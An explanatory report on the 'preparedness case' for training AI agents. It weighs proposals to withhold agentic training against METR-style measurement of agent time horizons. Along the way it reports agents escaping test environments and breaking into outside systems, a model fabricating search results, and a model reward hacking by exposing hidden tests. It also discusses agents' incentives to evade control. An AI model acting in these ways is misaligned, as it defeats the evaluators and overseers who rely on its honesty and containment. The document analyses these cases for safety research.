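# Does studying autonomous AI require building it? The preparedness case for training AI agents

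## Models, agents and the proposal not to train autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing actions and using software tools with little human direction. A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent asked to fix a faulty program searches the code, edits it, runs the tests and keeps editing until the tests pass. An agent's autonomy is how long and how widely it can act without human direction.

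Researchers disagree about whether companies should build such systems. One proposal is that frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, should keep improving reasoning and scientific skill but never train their strongest models to act on their own over long tasks. One reply is the preparedness case, the argument that people need real agents to study in order to properly develop the measurements, defences, rules and skills that reduce harm if dangerous agents appear. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "not training autonomy" means, and the published proposals differ on this more than their titles suggest.

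### How a model becomes an agent

Suppose a family of four has to reach a wedding in another city by two o'clock on Saturday and can spend at most 400 pounds on train tickets.

The core of a current AI system is a model. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network does well at some task. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate what people write. Someone who gave the wedding errand to a model that had only been pretrained would get a plausible continuation of the text, perhaps an itinerary with invented departure times or another paragraph of a worried relative's email.

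Everything after pretraining is post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the developer adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three kinds of training. In training for reasoning, the model produces a private chain of thought before it answers, and is rewarded for solving problems whose answers can be checked. Agentic training uses rewards or demonstrations to teach the model to complete long, multi-step tasks with tools. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict those raters would approve of.

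To train an agent, a developer builds a practice environment, such as a working copy of a ticket website, and gives the model the errand. The model outputs a command, the environment carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next command. The full record of commands and results is called a trajectory. Developers can use good trajectories as examples for the model to copy. They can also let the model make many attempts and reward the right outcome, in this case four valid tickets, within budget, arriving before two. *MLExpert* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning engineering, reviews recent work using both methods. SWE-Gym trains coding agents on trajectories from environments where code actually runs, while WebRL and Search-R1 learn from environment feedback and rewards for outcomes. Such rewards are harder to use on long tasks, because a single score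 at the end may be the only feedback on forty separate choices. AgentFlow, also covered in the review, uses the outcome of the whole trajectory to train the decisions in between.

A model on its own only outputs text. A program called the scaffold turns that text into actions and returns the results to the model, which lets it act repeatedly. The scaffold's core can be very short. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces a multi-step agent to two lines of code, a loop that executes the next step for as long as the model's output calls for another. For the wedding, the scaffold would pass the errand and a list of tools to the model, run whichever search the output named, add the resulting timetable to the model's input and request the next step.

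Scaffolds and training overlap in practice. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes that developers retrain models to use tools and scaffolds better, and one system in the *MLExpert* review, Ornith-1.5, learns to construct its scaffold as part of reinforcement learning. An agent does not strictly need agentic training, however. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a suitable scaffold can direct even an untuned language model toward a goal. The scaffold writes the goal into the input at every turn, and the model outputs what a person with that goal would presumably have written. Such an agent might well find the family a train. Agentic training adds practice at handling problems that arise afterwards, such as a payment that returns an error at step thirty but may have gone through.

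### Reasoning skill, acting skill and permission

People who call an AI system "capable" often conflate its reasoning skill, its acting skill and its permissions. Suppose a family asks a system to book a trip. The system needs reasoning skill to find the best route from a page of timetables, and acting skill to complete the booking over many steps while seats sell out and prices change. The family and the developer set its permissions, including whether it has the credit card and whether it must ask before spending.

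*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) offers direct evidence that a model can reason well without acting well. In its experiments, models already specialised in long chains of thought often avoided calling the tools available to them on problems that demanded a lot of reasoning. When they were trained on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, they used tools actively and kept their strong reasoning. Models that learned reasoning and tool use together from the start did better than those that had specialised in reasoning before agentic training. The result has mixed implications for anyone who wants to hold back autonomy. A developer can evidently improve a model's reasoning without also making it a competent tool user, but a preliminary round of examples was enough to get these models using tools, so the gap may be easy to close.

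Permission can vary while both skills stay fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) keeps the model, tools and request the same and changes only the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In the wedding example, a parent acting as operator runs the search, and the system suggests trains on request. A parent acting as collaborator shares the work with the system and can take over at any moment. A parent acting as consultant leaves the planning and booking to the system, which pauses to ask whether the family would rather leave early or change trains twice. The paper calls this property autonomy, though it is closer to what this report calls permission. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

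Much of the case for withholding rests on a related division. Bengio and colleagues describe intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system) as the three pillars of agency. They argue that a system needs all three to pose a danger of escaping human control, and that removing any one would remove most of that danger. If they are right, society could give up only goal-directedness and keep intelligence and the science that comes with it.

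### Limits in training and limits in use

Withholding means deciding not to give frontier models agentic training. The alternative, restriction, is to train agents and limit their use. For a family planning a trip, a model without agentic training can write an excellent itinerary, but a parent has to buy the tickets. A restricted agent could also make the purchase, but it stops at the payment page because its scaffold requires a parent to click.

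These look nearly alike to the family, but they differ in what the developer has in its data centre. A restricted agent keeps its full ability, and whoever controls the scaffold can lift the restriction by editing a program. Researchers can also study that full ability, which is why supporters of the preparedness case prefer restriction. Aguirre draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He warns that once a company has built a system at great cost, there is enormous pressure to deploy it and a temptation to leak or steal it, so building first and judging the danger afterwards is "a dangerous road".

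Regulation can apply to how agents are trained or to how they operate. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents based on the action sequences they carry out autonomously, which concerns operation more than training. Other proposals extend to training.

### What each proposal would forbid

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes the most explicit proposal for a ban. It proposes that regulators forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper argues that if a system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control over it if it gets the chance. It adds that tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to reveal this tendency. This conflicts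 with the preparedness case, because if tests miss the danger, building agents to test them improves safety much less than it seems to. However, the ban would apply only above a capability threshold, so weaker agents would remain available for study.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI instead of agents, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Asked about the wedding, it would give the probability that the 9.40 train arrives before two, but its training would not have given it the goal of getting the family there. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared current training to training an actor, who imitates or pleases people, and the proposed training to training a psychologist, who works out why people say what they say. The precautionary argument for this change is that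 loss of control to AI agents would be extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is, so one should avoid experiments that could end in catastrophe.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current, mathematical version of the proposal. It defines a Predictor, Q, that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an approximation of the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D). This posterior is the probability of y given prior assumptions, the context x and a fixed dataset D. The dataset distinguishes "the railway's website says the train arrives at 1.15" from "the train arrives at 1.15", so that the Predictor treats what people say as evidence to explain. Training may reward only fit to the data, never a prediction's effects after release. This rules out any reinforcement learning that would induce a preference about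 future states of the world.

When the system has to act, separate, auditable scaffold code carries out the action, subject to a guardrail. The guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it abstains, and blocks the answer when the difference exceeds a threshold, α. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. The argument is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible Predictors and which training does not reward. The proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and the paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that sorts claims from facts. The proof also applies only to the Predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, says in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has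 no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top, and names agentic extensions as a current research direction.

Scientist AI is therefore stricter than withholding in one way, because a developer who only skipped agentic training would still be imitating human text and rewarding human approval, which Bengio counts as sources of goals that nobody chose. It is also looser in that it allows agents around the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents, such as a driving system, might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough.

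Aguirre's proposal targets systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre thinks any two of these can make a useful tool, but a system with all three could replace people and escape their control. Governments would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10^27 arithmetic operations, which is more than any system trained by March 2025 had used, and cap the speed of running models at 10^20 operations per second. Below those caps, developers of systems strong in all three properties would need official approval of a safety and security plan before training, and of a safety case before deployment. They would also face strict liability, meaning they would be responsible for harm even if they were not at fault. Developers of systems strong in only two properties would have to register them before training, and could escape strict liability by showing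 that the system is weak, narrow or "passive".

Under Aguirre's definition, a passive system must have very limited ability to carry out complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. A highly capable general model with no agentic training would fail that test if a simple scaffold let it book train travel on its own. Aguirre's proposal is therefore stricter than withholding agentic training, because it also covers autonomy that someone could easily add later.

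*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note that the research organisation Forethought describes as work in progress, proposes a narrower restriction. It would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a threshold of computation and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Forethought argues that AI able to automate AI research would speed up progress so sharply that people would have little time to respond to anything else. Companies could go on developing other capabilities, and governments would pay for helpful ones such as forecasting and policy analysis. The restriction depends on these capabilities rather than on autonomy, so it would not cover an agent that books travel, however independent,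 but might cover a model that designs better chips and never acts. Forethought expects this approach to be more acceptable to industry than a general ban and to weaken other countries' reasons to race.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems on five levels by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Above that, the output picks between two branches of the program, then selects a tool and its settings, then controls the loop of a multi-step agent. At the top level, the model creates new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only this last level, which they define as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and they consider semi-autonomous systems a better balance of risk and benefit. From a survey of agent products and research,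 they conclude that risks to people grow with each piece of control a user gives up, and that the gravest are risks to life. A multi-step agent with a fixed list of booking functions would be within their limit. A coding agent is a harder case because it writes and runs code as its ordinary work, so whether it is within the limit depends on whether the constraints around it hold. The limit therefore applies to the whole system, and it permits agentic training of the model inside.

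Proposals that rely on keeping a model passive share the difficulty that someone might convert it into an agent, as their proponents acknowledge. Bengio and colleagues write that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They propose guardrails and law to address this. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Forethought identifies a similar risk in its own scheme, where outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. How easily a model can be converted also matters to the preparedness case, because researchers could convert an easily modified model for a test.

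As of December 2026, frontier developers routinely include agentic training when they make advanced models, and agents are ordinary products. An Anthropic study of how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026 drew on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. Bengio recounts cases in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks. Withholding agentic training now would affect the next generation of models but leave current agents in use.

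## The argument, premise by premise

The preparedness case is mostly about that next generation, and no single text makes the whole of it. Assembled from several, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. To reduce harm from agents, people need to measure what agents can do, run experiments on how they misbehave, build defences and give lawmakers evidence.
2. This work requires real agents whose abilities are near the frontier.
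3. Substitutes, such as weaker agents, chatbots and theory, lose much of the value.
4. Dangerous agents are likely to appear whether or not a given developer trains them.
5. What people learn by building agents outweighs the cost of building them.

Therefore, frontier developers should train agents and study them rather than withhold agentic training.

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects premise 1. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as areas where the company's preparedness must improve "quickly and dramatically". Even Aguirre's proposal relies on safety cases, which require measurements.

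The other premises are different kinds of claim. Some are about method, and experiments can help to show whether researchers need real agents and how much they lose by using substitutes. Whether dangerous agents will appear anyway is a forecast about companies and governments. Premise 5 is a judgment about benefits and drawbacks, and it depends on all the other premises. There would be little reason to train agents for study if a chatbot in a simple scaffold could teach researchers nearly as much. And if withholding kept dangerous agents from appearing, researchers would have much less to prepare for.

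Premise 4 also changes when a group makes the decision. A single company can correctly point out that its rivals are training agents, but all the frontier developers together cannot, because those rivals are part of the group. For them, the premise has to mean that someone outside the group would build dangerous agents, which is harder to show.

### Where the argument came from

Most parts of the argument appeared within a few months around the start of 2023, when the best public models could barely act at all. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) gave an early version of the claim about substitutes, which he called the lab mice problem. AI systems were not advanced enough to deceive or manipulate people, so researchers trying to understand such behaviour were like someone studying human medicine using only mice. Karnofsky was explaining why safety research is hard,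 not arguing for building agents. He also warned that a more capable system could hide its bad behaviour from testers, or behave well only while people still had power over it. If so, researchers might learn less than they hope from strong systems as well as weak ones.

Beth Barnes strongly influenced the emphasis on measurement. She led an evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and gave a talk about it in early 2023. Barnes reasoned that if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous AI system, it will probably be because they wrongly thought it was safe, or because they expected a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. Good tests would help with both problems by correcting the mistaken belief and letting companies agree in advance on the result that should trigger stronger safeguards.

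Barnes's team was testing whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one trial, the team put text-davinci-003, an OpenAI text model, in a small scaffold and asked it to improve the scaffold's code. The model searched the file, got a blank result and then produced an invented summary of the results. The team had made an agent out of a text model instead of waiting for OpenAI to train one, though its method included some extra training in tool use. The talk therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that testers need agents than to the claim that developers must train them.

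OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argued for gaining experience with AI gradually. (OpenAI uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than people.) OpenAI proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems so that society could adapt gradually and avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It thought planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and it reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The blogger Scott Alexander restated this reasoning in his post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that preparation goes better when "we've got concrete AIs to think about". OpenAI also argued for a form of premise 4, that it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever.

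The fullest argument about research came a few weeks later in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models:

- The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.
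- Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.

All four reasons concern size and general ability. None is about agents, and Anthropic wrote that it "remains to be determined" whether future systems would act independently or merely produce information for people. Anthropic also described an alternative to much of today's agentic training, which it called process-oriented learning. Developers using this method reward a model for following sound steps that people can understand, not for reaching the result. Anthropic suggested that limiting training to this method might be the simplest way to ease many problems. A reader in 2023 could have accepted Anthropic's whole case for frontier access and still opposed rewarding models for finishing long tasks by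 any method that worked.

People who worked on evaluations extended the argument from large models to agents. Paul Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that understanding agents lowers risk and that neglecting them would create an overhang, meaning undeveloped capability that a little investment could release quickly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say now

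Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made the extension explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense at the time, because the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. Amodei now wants to slow down, and believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

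The comparison with bacteria supports the claim that systems unable to act are poor substitutes for agents, although it comes from someone whose company sells agents. But if today's agents are a gold mine for research, researchers can learn a great deal without the next generation, and the knowledge to be gained is a weaker reason for training it soon. Amodei accepts only part of this conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's strategy of reducing risk by building carefully has not changed, and that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build it safely.

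OpenAI has also kept its view. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and learning from each, one of the most important things the company has worked out. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds a stronger form of premise 2, in which agents help do the research as well as being studied. OpenAI believes that making enough progress on alignment will require AI systems to "iterate alongside us".

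In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both companies still think they learn by building, but their view of the downsides has changed, since each now wants conditions on how fast the building goes.

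Neither has given up premise 4, which critics find suspiciously convenient. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies to Amodei that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Karpf adds that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Frontier developers are poor judges of whether dangerous agents will appear, since that depends largely on what they themselves do.

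Zvi Mowshowitz also supports this premise in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that competition will push people to remove whatever limits developers build in: "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." His argument would hold even if every frontier developer stopped at non-agentic models, as long as outsiders could get access to those models. But it also makes premise 3 harder to defend, since researchers could turn non-agentic models into agents too.

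### Three meanings of "requires"

The word "requires" in premise 2 can mean that the work is impossible without agents, that it is impractical without them, or that it would merely be slower or more expensive. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and Anthropic's 2023 essay contains all three within a few paragraphs. Anthropic expected convincing evidence of danger to "only be possible" with large models, called some problems "difficult or intractable" without near-human-level systems, and worried that keeping careful researchers far behind the frontier would mean "dramatically slowing down" their work.

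If "requires" means that studying autonomous AI is impossible without building it, premise 2 is false as a general claim, because useful substitutes exist. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers can measure perplexity straight after pretraining. It cannot show whether an agent would disregard an instruction on the second day of a job, but it tracks the growth of the underlying ability.

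The strict meaning does fit a narrower class of facts, those about how a particular agent behaves over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, and then restored limited access. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training for this helped. Nobody could have learned these things from single answers. But OpenAI was partly learning to repair failures that it would not have had if it had never trained such a model.

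If "requires" means that studying autonomous AI without building it is impractical, premises 2 and 3 are both plausible. Substitutes exist, but their answers are too unreliable or come too late. This is the most defensible version of the case, and the one that Amodei's comparison with bacteria fits best. But how late is too late depends on when dangerous agents will arrive, so this version relies heavily on premise 4. For example, a method that avoids agents might take three years longer to produce a good test. It would be useless if a reckless competitor were six months behind, but might be adequate if the leading developers and their governments had agreed to slow down.

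If "requires" means only that research would be slower or more expensive without building autonomous AI, premise 2 is easy to accept but gives the conclusion little support. Premise 3 then claims only that substitutes lose some value, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 5. A supporter must show that the time saved is worth the added danger. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023 when it wrote that researchers must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology in the name of safety.

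The truth of premises 1 and 4 doesn't depend on this choice, because premise 1 lists the work but not what it requires, and premise 4 is a forecast.

### Building, releasing and racing

The preparedness case does not depend on the two other arguments companies often make alongside it, one for releasing AI widely and one for staying ahead of competitors.

OpenAI's 2023 statement moves almost directly from building systems to releasing them. It argues that more use of AI will generally do good, and that wide access leads to more and better research. A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), explains the reasoning. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it made sense to treat each early system with more caution than its power seemed to justify. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the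 next one safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Someone can agree with Brundage and still accept the preparedness case. The failures that OpenAI described in July 2026 came to light during limited, monitored use inside the company. Wide release would have revealed other things, such as how strangers misuse a system, but it would also have exposed many more people to the failures. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some future models might be too risky for ordinary release. It suggested testing these models in secure settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing technologies developed by the models rather than the models themselves.

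The argument for staying ahead is harder to separate, because premise 2 requires agents near the frontier. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier technology, and he lists a failed training run and a missed technical breakthrough as threats to that work. If every company follows this reasoning, each pushes forward the frontier that the others are trying to stay near. But the premise doesn't specify where the frontier should be. If all the leading developers slowed down together, their researchers would still have near-frontier agents and would have longer to study each one.

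Amodei similarly distinguishes a "Race to the Top" from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a Race to the Top, a company adopts good practices and relies on competition for staff and customers to spread them. But Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company can therefore sincerely believe the preparedness case and still make the race faster.

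### Volcanoes and nuclear weapons

Preparing for a danger does not always require building it. In the spring of 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines became active after about five centuries of quiet. Philippine and American scientists recorded its earthquakes, measured the sulphur dioxide it gave off and mapped the deposits of earlier eruptions to see how far the next one might reach. None of this work made the volcano more dangerous. Tens of thousands of people left the area before the main eruption on June 15.

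The volcanologists did have a real volcano to study, and the records of many others. The example therefore supports the claim that people learn most from the real thing, and counts only against the claim that they must create it. Unlike volcanoes, frontier agents exist only if somebody builds them, but premise 4 predicts that somebody will. A developer that withheld agentic training could then study its competitors' agents without building its own. Premise 4 therefore partly undermines the conclusion it is supposed to support, at least for a single developer.

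Supporters of the case have two replies. First, research that examines a model's internal workings or retrains it requires more than access through an outside interface, as Anthropic noted in 2023. Competitors would have to grant deeper access, and Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic is a step in that direction. Second, a developer that waits for a competitor's dangerous agent would begin studying it only after the danger had arrived, whereas volcanologists had studied many eruptions before Pinatubo.

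Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since people make them. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories now maintain the warheads with computer simulations and with experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. This is at most a partial counterexample to premise 3, because the scientists check their simulations against measurements from the old explosions. A country that had never tested a weapon would have far less reason to trust the same software.

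AI developers already have the equivalent of those measurements in several years of records of agents at work. For them, withholding agentic training from the next generation would resemble ending nuclear testing more than never having tested. How well they could manage on past data depends on how different the next generation is. Weapons laboratories can stay close to designs that were tested in the old explosions, but AI developers change their models and training methods constantly. OpenAI warned in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The nuclear example is therefore a fair argument for relying on substitutes when new agents are much like today's, but a weak one when models change a great deal.

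### Learning early and learning late

The disagreement over premise 5 is an instance of a much older one about new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but do not know enough about its effects to decide how. Later they understand the effects, but by then so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

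AI agents fit this pattern fairly well. In early 2023, governments could have forbidden agentic training with little disruption, but Barnes's team was still watching a model make up the results of a file search. As of December 2026, researchers know far more about how agents fail, but many businesses already use them.

Supporters of the preparedness case take the dilemma as a reason to build early. If people study agents while they are still weak and few, they will know what to regulate before the technology becomes hard to change. The precautionary reply is that building agents also makes people depend on them. Because of the pressure to deploy that Aguirre describes, knowledge and dependence tend to grow together, and a government that waits for the knowledge may lose its chance to act on it. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove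 wrong. That favours a middle course, in which developers train agents but keep them in closed research settings where no customers come to rely on them. This course is reversible only if developers can resist the pressure to sell.

Aaron Wildavsky made a more confident case for experiment in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something until they have shown it will do no harm. He argued that people discover most hazards, and most remedies, by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that a society that forbids risky trials also loses the knowledge and wealth that would have protected it from other dangers. He thought safety usually comes more from resilience, the ability to recover from the unexpected, than from predicting every danger.

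OpenAI's account of its own history follows the same pattern. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text model, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

The precautionary reply to Wildavsky is that trial and error works only when people notice their errors and survive them. Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars, where a design fault tends to cause, at worst, a handful of accidents followed by a recall. An AI system capable of taking control might behave well in every test and fail only once it had the opportunity, when no recall would be possible. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws the strict conclusion that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would cause human extinction,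 people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. Wildavsky's defenders can answer that waiting has dangers too, but for agents this answer relies on premise 4, because waiting is most dangerous when someone else goes ahead.

So far the errors have been survivable. During internal tests of hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes using the lessons of such incidents to improve monitoring, security and incident response, as Wildavsky would have recommended. Amodei agrees that the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

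OpenAI has itself moved some way towards precaution. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is milder than the rule Wildavsky attacked, because it would require evidence about the risk rather than proof that there is none. But developers would still have to make part of the safety argument before the trial, when they can use only what they have learned from earlier models.

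## What it takes to measure autonomy

Premise 2 is easiest to check for measurement, because the best-known method of measuring autonomy is public and readers can see where it requires an agent. The method was developed by METR, the nonprofit that Beth Barnes's evaluation project became. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unit in March 2025, when the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

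A horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can keep going by itself, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organisation updates as it tests new models. When agents complete a task, they typically finish several times faster than people.

### Tasks with more than one step

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between one and thirty seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and a chatbot can do this from the file names. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks under a minute "do not require agency".

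One of the longer tasks, at nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent must use example files to work out the rules for converting one data format into another, then write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a slow program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster.

A task's length depends on more than the total amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A tester cannot turn such a task into a fixed list of questions, because each question would depend on how the agent handled the earlier ones.

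### Timing people

METR measures how hard each task is by timing people doing it. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the people were professionals with about five years of relevant experience. On the main group of tasks, they worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed, and METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating. About 460 attempts at those tasks produced 286 usable successes.

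A task's official duration is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less distorted by very slow attempts than the ordinary mean. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour and the ordinary mean is 75 minutes. The researchers had to estimate the duration of 21 tasks themselves.

These people started each task without background knowledge, which makes a large difference to how long the work takes. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore about what a new employee could do in two hours.

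The steps so far don't require an AI system. Even if every AI company in a country had chosen not to train its models as agents, researchers there could still write the tasks and time people doing them.

### Scaffold, elicitation and scoring

The next step requires an agent, but a developer need not have trained it to act. METR puts the model in a scaffold that lets it run commands on a computer and shortens the record of earlier steps when it grows too long for the model's input. Kwa and colleagues used one basic scaffold for most models, but not for o1-preview and o1, early OpenAI reasoning models that seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and "generally acting as an agent". It took extra work, but METR could measure o1 with a slightly different scaffold, and it still came out above the long-run trend. Of the models in the study, o1 is the closest to what withholding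 agent training would produce, a model much better at reasoning than at acting, although it may have had some practice with tools.

That extra work is an example of elicitation, which means trying to bring out the full ability a model already has through prompts, tools or light training. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks, so that they don't tune it to the tasks they test it on. The agent attempts each task six times, for about a thousand runs in total, and the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

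A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. Staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them.

Strong agents can reveal weaknesses in a test that its designers missed. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model that could only answer questions would not have exposed these flaws. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the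 cheating attempts.

Records of failed runs are also useful because they can show mistakes that have no equivalent in a question-and-answer test. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failures from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that was not working in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. However, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks o1 failed were harder.

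### From scores to a time horizon

METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

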